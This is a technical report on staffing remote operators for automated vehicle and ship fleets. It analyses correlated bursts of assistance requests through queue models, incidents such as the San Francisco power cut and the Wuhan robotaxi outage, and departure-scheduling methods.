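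A company therefore needs to know how many vehicles each kind of event could affect. Its own records may not be enough. If a kind of event happens once every five years on average, a year of records has an 82% chance of containing none. Someone then has to use weather history, maps of the power grid and knowledge of what the vehicles share to judge which bursts are credible.

### Can the vehicles stop and wait?

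If every vehicle could stop safely and wait, a burst would only cause delays. This is the best argument for assigning many vehicles to each operator, and it is partly right, since the burst limit in the example rises by one vehicle for every two extra minutes of tolerable wait.

However, a cause that makes vehicles stop can also make stopping dangerous. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky, which was off the Norwegian coast in a storm in March 2019, with 15-metre waves and 1,373 people on board. Its four diesel generators, which also powered its propulsion, were low on lubricating oil. According to Porathe, the oil probably sloshed about in the waves and set off low-pressure alarms, which led the automation to shut the generators down to protect them.

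Shutting down an engine that is short of oil is sensible if the other engines are still running or the ship is in harbour. But all four engines shut down in a storm, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding on the shoals before the crew restarted the first generators. The explanation was provisional, because the final accident report had not appeared when Porathe wrote, but the loss of all power is not in doubt. It shows that a response that is safe for one machine may be dangerous when several machines respond that way at once.

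MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships (2012–2015), planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with shore. Porathe, who worked on the project, later argued in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that this "might not always be the smartest action". A ship in mid-ocean with no other ship within 30 nautical miles might as well keep going for a while, but a ship in a busy lane in the English Channel should leave the lane before it stops.

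Automated cars face the same choice between stopping at once and first reaching a better place. Vay delivers rental cars by remote driving in Las Vegas, and *Vay deployment of tele-driven cars* (2024) raises the question of whether a large communications failure, for example after an earthquake, would strand all the company's cars in travel lanes and block emergency vehicles. Traffic can usually get round one stopped car, but twenty in the same few streets may leave no way round and also delay the staff sent to move them.

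The objection therefore holds only for vehicles that can stop somewhere harmless without human advice in the conditions that caused the burst. A company would have to show that its vehicles can do this on flooded streets and at dark junctions, not just on ordinary roads.

### Can a larger pool absorb the peak?

In the running example, ten operators could supervise 134 vehicles if failures were independent. If one event hits all 134, ten vehicles get help immediately and the last waits about 25 minutes. If it hit all three vehicles supervised by a lone operator, the last would wait four minutes. The wait is longer in the large pool because pooling works efficiently on ordinary days, so the company could assign each operator about 13 vehicles instead of three.

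Theory supports the same conclusion. In Daw and colleagues' model of remote support, each vehicle sends a batch of tasks, but they note that batches can also come from bursts of requests or closely spaced groups of vehicles. When batches are large, the queue rises suddenly and then drains gradually. *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a reworked version of the paper, finds no economy of scale as batches grow, so a batch twice as large needs about twice as many operators for the same level of service. If a storm hits a fixed share of a city's fleet, doubling the fleet doubles the batch and so roughly doubles the number of operators needed.

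Pooling across cities works better, because operators who serve other cities can help when a storm hits one. Suppose ten cities have 100 vehicles each, with a correlation of 0.05 within each city and none between cities. The standard deviation of the total number needing help is then 30% of the average, compared with 87% for 1,000 vehicles in one city. It would be 12% if all 1,000 were independent, so correlation within cities still more than doubles the standard deviation. The benefit of pooling disappears if a software fault or cloud failure affects every city.

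A lockdown in one city could cause long waits even with a national pool of operators. The 147,000 vehicles in the lockdown example are those on the road in Boston at an average moment. They make up only 1.2% of the 12 million that *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* estimates for the whole country. If all the operators in Goodall's national estimate were on duty and each vehicle needed only five minutes, the last vehicle would still wait more than half an hour.

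### Will better automation remove the problem?

As software improves, vehicles ask for help less often, but whether bursts also become rarer depends on which requests disappear. In the example with eight vehicles, 95% of requests are independent and 5% come from shared events. If better software removes 90% of the independent requests and none of the shared ones, 9.5 independent and 5 shared requests remain out of every 100 original requests. The shared portion rises from 5% to about 34%.

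Neglect time rises from 30 minutes to about 207, and the formula's fan-out rises from 16 to about 104. But an event that hits all eight vehicles still happens every ten hours of neglected operation, and the last vehicle still waits 14 minutes on average. If the company used the formula and assigned the operator 104 vehicles, the last one would wait almost three and a half hours.

Software can also reduce shared requests, for instance by having vehicles treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. If it removed 90% of both kinds of request, shared events would occur every 100 hours instead of every ten. Bursts of requests would be rarer but just as large. They would get smaller only if some of the vehicles affected by an event could get through it without help.

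Better automation may even lengthen the interactions that remain. Porathe expects operators of mature autonomous ships to lose skills because they will seldom need to intervene. If the same happens to remote assistants, they will be out of practice when a storm brings the hardest requests. Companies can train for this, but they would not see the need from interaction times measured on ordinary days.

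Improved software is a good reason to raise the number of vehicles per operator only if the company has also checked what happens when many vehicles request help at once. The largest reductions in operator workload come from eliminating routine requests, which are the least useful for predicting demand during a storm.

### A dispatch centre in normal and emergency conditions

Cummings and colleagues used a simulation to compare normal and emergency operations at the same centre. They modelled a dispatcher for the North Carolina Turnpike Authority and used interviews to list 13 existing tasks, such as managing incidents and posting messages on road signs. They added three tasks for automated vehicles: occasionally controlling state-owned vehicles remotely, talking to passengers, and checking on platoons (groups of trucks that drive close together).

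Each scenario was simulated for 2,000 eight-hour shifts to measure the dispatcher's utilisation, the share of the shift spent working. Earlier research suggested that sustained utilisation above 70% leads to overwork. The centre formally declares an emergency about six times a year, for example when it has to reverse lanes for a hurricane evacuation. The worst case assumes that overcautious automated vehicles cause about three times as many calls.

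| One dispatcher | Normal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| With automated vehicles | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| With automated vehicles, worst case | 92.8% | 96.8% |

Cummings and colleagues write that emergencies clearly increase the dispatcher's load, but their averages for the existing tasks fall slightly. This is probably because the emergency model omits some paperwork, such as response plans and reports from traffic detectors, while other work becomes more frequent or takes longer. The average can therefore stay about the same even when more urgent tasks replace ones that could wait all shift.

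The added tasks show more clearly that many urgent calls can be late even when utilisation is low. In the model, a call for remote control comes every 100 minutes on average in normal conditions and every 75 in an emergency. If calls arrived at random, their lengths were exponentially distributed and the dispatcher had no other work, remote control would keep the dispatcher busy only 20% of the time in normal conditions and 27% in an emergency. About 19% and 26% of calls, respectively, would still wait longer than the one minute allowed.

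Adding a second dispatcher who shares all the tasks lowers average utilisation per dispatcher from 82% to about 54% in normal conditions. Hiring a specialist for automated vehicles works less well, because the regular dispatcher is still busy about 76% of the time, while the specialist is busy only 15%, or 20% in an emergency. Two dispatchers who share tasks stay at or below 70% on average in an emergency and reach about 83% in the worst case. But some shifts reach 100% in every scenario, and the researchers suggest calling in a third person for those.

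The simulation supports sharing work and planning separately for emergencies, but it probably understates bursts of calls. Each task has its own arrival rate, so an emergency makes calls for remote control a third more frequent but doesn't cause several vehicles to call in the same minute. The simulated dispatchers also look after a road network instead of a fleet, and they only occasionally deal with automated vehicles. The percentages therefore don't show how many robotaxis one person can supervise.

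### Several ships in the same weather

Research on unmanned ships has produced more explicit staffing plans. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) presented the MUNIN project's proposal of one operator for every six ships. Each group of 30 ships would have five operators, one relief operator, a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and one situation room.

The project designed this for cargo ships on long ocean voyages. Porathe explains that an operator would supervise six ships in open ocean with little other traffic. The operator would have fewer in complex waters, and probably only one during mooring. Six therefore applies to calm conditions, but a storm can change the conditions for every ship in an area at once.

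The shared staff may limit the plan more than the six-to-one ratio does. In MUNIN's design, the operator and the captain go to the situation room together when a ship needs precise remote handling. If two of the 30 ships need this in the same storm, one has to wait, even if several operators are free. Ships at sea can often wait longer than cars in traffic, but Viking Sky lost all power about 20 minutes after that afternoon's first alarms.

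*Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes simulator tests of the project's proposal. Most scenarios involved a problem on one ship. In an extra round in May 2015, participants monitored six ships while multiple alerts came from one or two of them and radio calls added distraction. They generally coped well, using their experience at sea to decide what to do first, but the parallel events demanded more attention. The researchers called the result for two simultaneous events "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data, and warned that more complex events might still overload an operator.

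The test put only two of the six ships in trouble, whereas a shared storm could affect all of them, and even for two ships the result was inconclusive. The project's remote manoeuvring system, which operators would need when a ship could not handle the weather itself, failed its own test. MacKinnon and colleagues attributed this mainly to operators' unfamiliarity with the ship and to the system's limited functions. The tests therefore support having one person monitor six ships when most of them are fine, but they do not show that one person could help all six through the same storm.

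Other designs let several operators share several ships. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes an algorithm that assigns tasks to operators according to their mental load. The design is based on the assumption that people need to intervene only in extreme and very rare situations. If weather causes such situations on many ships at once, there may be no operator free to take another task.

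In practice, one operator still supervises well under six ships. Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates autonomous ships, had one technician on shore look after three vessels at once, according to Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore*, which dates the end of internal testing to February 2026. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes one person moving ashore while other crew stayed on the bridge. The technician could therefore rely on people on board, unlike someone supervising empty ships. Two of the three vessels were ferries that cross the same fjord, so a single storm could easily affect both.

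## Fleet-wide failures on real roads

The best-documented fleet-wide failure on real roads happened during a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo and the city have both published accounts of that day. They agree that help came too slowly but differ on when the trouble began.

### The San Francisco power cut

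A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

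The two main accounts are filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, replied on 13 February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

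| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
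| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue during a fire; a dispatcher is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall | Waymo |
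| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems with automated vehicles than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still off | Waymo |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about two per vehicle. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to move the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's statement that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled counts each stop as a separate vehicle.

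The count is a poor measure of how much the cars obstructed traffic. It includes stops due to ordinary congestion, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. It leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. Waymo gave no durations. If each stop lasted only two minutes, the total would be 53 hours, but the true total could be several times that.

Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure counts crossings, so a junction that fifty cars crossed counts fifty times. Neither Waymo nor the city gave the number of signals that lost power. The 7,000 crossings don't yield a success rate, because Waymo did not report how many followed a long wait or how many of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals.

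### How the backlog formed

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car can keep driving during many of Waymo's other requests, but for this one it waits at the junction, where only a short delay is tolerable.

According to Waymo, agents usually answer these requests promptly. On 20 December, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed at their junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages, but with a larger fleet they produced bursts of requests.

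Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the published numbers don't show why the backlog became so bad. Suppose all of the roughly 70 agents Waymo reported in February 2026 had been free and each confirmation had taken 30 seconds. They could have answered about 140 requests a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, the agents could have handled them in about 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over many hours.

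A backlog could form, however, if most agents were busy elsewhere. With only 20 agents free, capacity would fall to 40 requests a minute. If 5,000 requests arrived over two hours, or about 42 a minute, the backlog would reach 200 by the end, and the last car would wait five minutes. Longer reviews would reduce capacity in the same way.

The surge came at about 5 p.m., although signals had already been dark for hours. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the outage had lasted into the evening on a scale that challenged a cautious system, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The surge also coincided with nightfall, when unlit signals may be harder to recognise, but Waymo did not give this as a reason.

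Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, offered other explanations within days in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelling them as speculation. Wireless networks might have failed, preventing advice from reaching the cars. The cars' software might have rejected the advice. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, which could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

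If Waymo's account is right, the network did not fail completely, because requests had to arrive to form a backlog. It may have failed partially, since Axios reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Poor handling of requests could explain the gap between the apparent capacity and the result, but so could a shortage of free agents. Operator capacity is therefore the best-supported limit, though the evidence for it comes from Waymo, which employed the operators.

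### What the city recorded

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents, immobilised Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures serious undercounts because its staff prioritised running the service over writing reports. It also cautions that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

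The city's records raise doubts about Waymo's account of the early afternoon. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But firefighters had to move a Waymo at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., and calls to the hotline began about two hours before the surge in requests. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, testified that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately". Both accounts could be true if the early problems had causes other than dark signals, such as cars caught near a fire scene, but then the backlog would explain only some of the day's problems.

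Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved automated vehicles, and suspected there were many more.

The hotline also had a queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie began texting Waymo at 5:46 p.m., when a car was keeping a fire engine from the fire on Grant Avenue, and sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

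The 31 calls over five hours kept an average of about 0.5 dispatchers on the line at any moment, so these calls alone should not have overwhelmed a hotline with several free staff. Perhaps other callers filled the hotline, very few people were answering, or staff kept callers on hold while they tried to get a car moved. Waymo later told supervisors that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed the hotline. The hotline and the assistance service may therefore share staff, especially since the Event Response Team, which deals with the police, is part of Waymo's 70 agents.

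The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency centre. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

### The March hearing and the regulators

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo and city officials on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, accepted responsibility for the gaps in communication that evening. He said Waymo had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. The company had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic and may have made recalling hundreds of cars seem unnecessary.

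Deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt described a Waymo that had entered an area the city had told companies to avoid (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. City officials and Waymo agreed that first responders should not have to move stopped robotaxis.

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles it had per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the committee then voted to file the matter. The committee adopted no findings, and San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis.

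The state has done little more to establish what happened. In May 2026 CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) linked this request to the blackout. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. On 14 August the staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan, which allowed its paid service to expand. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block trolley tracks. The staff set this protest aside in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on the road.

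The proposed CPUC *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) followed on 4 September. It covers permits, airports and vehicles built without driver controls, and does not list stoppages among its issues. The explanation for the backlog therefore comes from Waymo's own statements and testimony, and no regulator has published an independent reconstruction.

### When robotaxis block one another

A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved more than one automated vehicle. Fortune (2025) reported that one resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Smith noticed in images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. He said that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

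Suppose three robotaxis are standing in a single lane at a dark junction. The front car has asked for confirmation, and the two behind have asked for a way round it, although there is none. Each request takes an agent one minute. If the agent answers the front car first, all three drive off after one minute, and the other two requests lapse. If the agent starts at the back, the first two answers achieve nothing, and all three cars stand for three minutes. This raises the total standing time from three car-minutes to nine.

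A queue that takes requests in order of arrival will usually reach the front car first, because it stopped first. But if the first answer sent to that car does not work, it may have to ask again behind the others. The agent also has to recognise that the three requests come from the same jam. This may not happen in a pool, where three agents may each take one car and see only its surroundings.

Jams can also form where streets cross. If four robotaxis enter a junction from four directions and each is waiting for the space that the next one occupies, an operator cannot release any of them with a confirmation. One has to back up, and the car behind it may have to back up first. A field crew sent to retrieve the cars may be stuck in the same traffic.

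The queue models in the previous sections assume that a vehicle is driving again once the operator has finished with it. In a jam, it may still be unable to move and may soon send another request. Adding agents then helps less than the models predict unless someone decides which car to free first. The available records don't show how often this happened on 20 December. Waymo told the CPUC that some of its 1,593 stops may have come from cars yielding behind another stationary vehicle, but didn't say how many of those stationary vehicles were also Waymos.

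### A lost connection in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly one in ten stopped.

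The police were still investigating the cause at the time. A commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to a loss of contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. This explanation is not an official finding, but it fits the police's description and the simultaneous stops.

If this account is right, communications and the cars' own software were the limits. No number of remote assistants could have helped, because the cars could not connect to them. The lost connection blocked the roads only because the software stopped the cars in their lanes instead of driving them somewhere safer.

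The police reported no injuries, but several following vehicles could not stop in time and hit stationary robotaxis, according to 凤凰网. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Neither the SOS button nor the rear-seat phone brought effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) also reported that emergency calls had failed in some cars.

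Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan, and most of the cars were still parked in July. China had also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, and resumed that month (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). A draft national standard completed in June would require automated vehicles to use their on-board systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

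### Floods and roadworks

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because their software might slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, says that a flooded road can make a car lose control. The recall covered two generations of Waymo's driving system, so a storm could expose the same weakness in every affected car on the road.

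Later that month an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and stopped. By the next day the company had paused rides in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities because of heavy rain, according to *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026). The limit was the vehicles' shared software, which could not reliably keep them out of deep water, though only one stranded car is on record. Because Waymo took the cars off the road, the rain did not test how many requests the assistants could have handled.

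The software also handled roadworks badly. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing their repeated entry into zones where people were working, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries in the construction zones.

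The three cars ran the same software and entered the same roadworks, so they probably made the same mistake, although the department has not published a technical cause. Kelety does not report whether any of them requested remote assistance. If none did, more remote assistants would have made no difference.

### The missing figures

Researchers could use the San Francisco blackout to test the queue models in this report. They could calculate the expected waits from the number of requests each minute and the number of agents available, then compare them with the actual waits. Most of these figures are not public.

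| Figure | Use in the test | What is public for 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in each minute | Size and timing of the burst | Volume far above normal from about 5 p.m. |
| Agents on duty and qualified for these requests | Capacity | None for that day; about 70 worldwide in February 2026 |
| Agent's time per request | Capacity | None |
| Time from request to answer | Result to compare with the prediction | Longer than typical |
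| Length and place of each stop | Share of stops that exceeded the tolerable wait | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more |
| Requests that lapsed or that cars had to repeat | Work the agents avoided or did twice | None |

Even two or three of these figures would help, because a rule known as Little's law connects them:

average number of cars waiting = requests per minute × average wait in minutes

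The rule holds for almost any queue over a long enough period, regardless of the order in which agents answer requests. If 40 requests arrived each minute and cars waited five minutes on average, about 200 cars were waiting at a typical moment. Waymo could publish the request rate and the average wait without revealing where any car was, and outsiders could then check whether the implied number of waiting cars was consistent with the stops Waymo logged.

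At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo withheld the number of stops and the timeline of the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but maintained that its regular stoppage data are confidential.

The CPUC already collects some of the missing data by requiring companies to report stoppage events every quarter, under rules summarised in its *Rule 16.6 Request for Extension of Time to Comply with D.24-11-002* (2025). San Francisco cannot see the detailed reports because Waymo claims they are confidential, and the city has asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads. It wants the number, length and location of stops so that it can plan for emergencies.

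Those records would show how long streets were blocked, but not whether too few agents were on duty. A car that stood for ten minutes may have waited nine minutes for an agent's answer, or it may have received the answer after one minute and then been stuck behind another robotaxi. Telling these cases apart requires the time of each request and reply, which Waymo presumably records.

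## Spacing vehicles so that foreseeable requests do not coincide

Many requests come from places a fleet manager can find on a map, such as a roundabout the software can't handle or roadworks that last a month. A manager who knows when each vehicle will reach such a place can time departures so that no two vehicles need the operator at once.

Nickerson and Skiena worked out how to space vehicles that drive themselves except in known difficult regions, so that their requests for the operator do not coincide. In their model, the vehicles keep moving at a planned speed, and the operator gives a vehicle full attention the whole time it is in a difficult region.

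### One route as a row of cells

On a six-minute route divided into one-minute cells, a vehicle might need the operator in cells 1, 2 and 6 and drive itself in the other three. Two vehicles on this route will need the operator at the same time if the gap between their departures equals the distance between any two of those cells. Those distances are 1, 4 and 5 minutes, so the second vehicle can leave 2 or 3 minutes after the first, or 6 or more minutes after it.

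With three vehicles, the gap between the first and the third must also be safe. A departure every three minutes works, because gaps of 3 and 6 minutes are both safe. In this table, ● marks a minute when a vehicle needs the operator and ○ marks a minute when it drives itself.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | | | | | | |
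| Second vehicle | | | | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | | | |
| Third vehicle | | | | | | | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |

No column contains two black circles. All three vehicles finish within 12 minutes, compared with 18 minutes if each waits for the previous one to arrive.

A planner who always picked the shortest safe gap would do worse. The second vehicle would leave 2 minutes after the first. The third could not leave 2 or 3 minutes after the second, because it would then be 4 or 5 minutes behind the first, and both of those gaps clash. It would have to leave 6 minutes after the second, and the last vehicle would finish after 14 minutes. Nickerson and Skiena also give an example in which a wider first gap shortens the whole schedule. The planner therefore has to compare complete schedules instead of adding one vehicle at a time.

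### Why different routes are hard to schedule

When vehicles take different routes, each has its own row of cells, and the planner slides the rows until no column contains two difficult cells. Nickerson and Skiena proved that deciding whether a schedule of a given length exists is NP-complete, so finding the shortest schedule is at least as hard. A computer can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

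Their proof shows that a fast scheduling method would also solve 3-Partition, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. For example, the puzzle might ask whether the numbers 26, 29, 30, 33, 37 and 45 can be divided into two groups of three that each add up to 100. The proof turns each number into a short route that needs the operator for that many minutes. It then adds two long routes, each with 101 difficult minutes, then 100 easy ones, then another 101 difficult ones.

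The difficult minutes of all eight routes add up to 604, so a 604-minute schedule leaves the operator no idle time. A stretch of 101 difficult minutes can't fit into a gap of 100, so the short routes have to fill both gaps exactly. They can do so only if the puzzle has a solution, meaning that the six numbers split into two groups that each add up to 100. Here the groups are 26 + 29 + 45 and 30 + 33 + 37. Six numbers are easy to sort by hand, but the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the length of the list.

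For a few vehicles, a computer can find the best schedule by trying every combination of departure times. Five vehicles with 60 possible departure minutes each have about 780 million combinations. Nickerson and Skiena considered an exhaustive search practical because they expected one person to direct at most about five robots. For twenty vehicles, the number of combinations has 36 digits, so a planner would need a faster method that finds a good schedule without guaranteeing the best one.

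### Effective fan-out

An operator could supervise any number of vehicles by sending them out one at a time, but would gain nothing from it. Nickerson and Skiena therefore measure how much a schedule speeds up the whole group:

effective fan-out = number of vehicles × travel time of one vehicle / time for all to finish

The schedule in the table has an effective fan-out of 3 × 6 / 12 = 1.5. The closest-gap schedule has 18 / 14 = 1.3, and sending vehicles one at a time always gives 1. The basic fan-out formula becomes travel time divided by time in difficult regions, which is 6 / 3 = 2 for this route.

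They compared the formula with simulated schedules. Each simulated figure below is the mean of 35 trials on random routes.

| Share of route that needs the operator | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out formula | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Effective fan-out, different routes | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Effective fan-out, one shared route | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The simulated figures are lower because the formula assumes that the operator is always busy. Dividing effective fan-out by the formula's prediction gives the share of time the operator works. In the example, this share is 1.5 / 2, or 75%, which matches the nine busy minutes out of 12 in the table. In the simulation, it is roughly 85% for different routes and 70% to 80% for a shared one. The operator is idle when no other vehicle's difficult stretch fits into the time available, and while the last vehicles drive the easy parts of their routes.

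Requests are harder to keep apart when vehicles share a route, because every vehicle has the same pattern of requests. If a gap between two vehicles makes their requests coincide, it does the same for every pair with that gap. Vehicles on different routes have different patterns, which are more likely to fit together. When 30% of a shared route was difficult, effective fan-out levelled off as the number of robots rose, and when 70% was difficult, it eventually fell.

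Even so, the schedules compare well with a queue of random requests. In the running example with sixteen vehicles, the operator was busy 86% of the time and 65% of requests waited more than two minutes. With different routes, the simulated operator was about as busy, but no vehicle had to wait in a difficult region. The comparison somewhat favors the schedules because the simulation included no unexpected failures and every vehicle kept exactly to its plan.

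The advantage of different routes may also be smaller in practice. Nickerson and Skiena point out that an operator who moves between different routes must switch context more often and may find each scene harder to understand. If that made each interaction 20% longer, the share of the route that needs attention would rise from 30% to 36%. An operator who was still busy 84% of the time would then have an effective fan-out of 2.3, no better than with one shared route.

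### When traffic upsets the schedule

In the three-vehicle schedule, a one-minute delay is enough to cause a clash. If traffic holds up the first vehicle for a minute before its last difficult cell, that vehicle needs the operator in minute 7, when the third vehicle enters its first difficult cell.

The planner could allow for either of two vehicles running a minute late by choosing a gap that would still be safe if it were a minute shorter or longer. On this route, the shortest such gap is seven minutes, which is longer than the whole trip. Nickerson and Skiena conclude that if traffic controls the spacing and the vehicles can't stop, the operator should send them through the city one at a time, which makes the effective fan-out 1.

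Allowing vehicles to stop restores most of the benefit. If the operator is busy, a vehicle pulls over before the difficult region and waits. In the example, the third vehicle waits one minute before its first difficult cell, and the second vehicle later waits one minute before its last difficult cell. All three finish after 13 minutes instead of 12, which gives an effective fan-out of 1.4.

This works only if there is somewhere harmless to stop, such as a lay-by before a roundabout. Because the manager knows where the difficult region is, staff can check for a stopping place before any vehicle uses the route. Dahiya and Smith (2023) account for limited waiting in route planning by looking for the fastest path for a robot that can wait only so long for a human helper, who is available only some of the time.

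The cells can also represent tunnels in which vehicles lose contact with the operator. A manager might allow only one vehicle in a tunnel at a time, so that if it has an accident there, the operator hasn't also lost touch with the others. But if vehicles can relay messages to one another, Nickerson and Skiena suggest keeping at least one outside the tunnel, within radio range of those inside. The spacing that keeps vehicles in contact may differ from the spacing that suits the operator's attention.

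### Routes that count the available operators

Changing the routes gives a planner more options than changing departure times alone. Hu and Samaranayake (2025), in *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving*, plan deliveries for automated vehicles that drive themselves on main roads but each need their own remote operator on local streets. Their method first finds cheap routes as if operators were unlimited. If too many vehicles would need an operator at once, it delays some departures. If delays can't remove the overlaps, it reroutes vehicles one by one, giving priority to those that save the most money by driving themselves. Vans with human drivers serve any remaining customers.

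Tests of the method used 23 artificial delivery problems with up to about 100 customers and roughly one operator for every three automated vehicles. In eight of them, delaying departures removed all the overlaps at no extra routing cost. The other 15 needed new routes. At best, routing costs were more than 37.5% lower than with human drivers alone, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that automated vehicles cost half as much per mile on main roads and 20% more on local streets.

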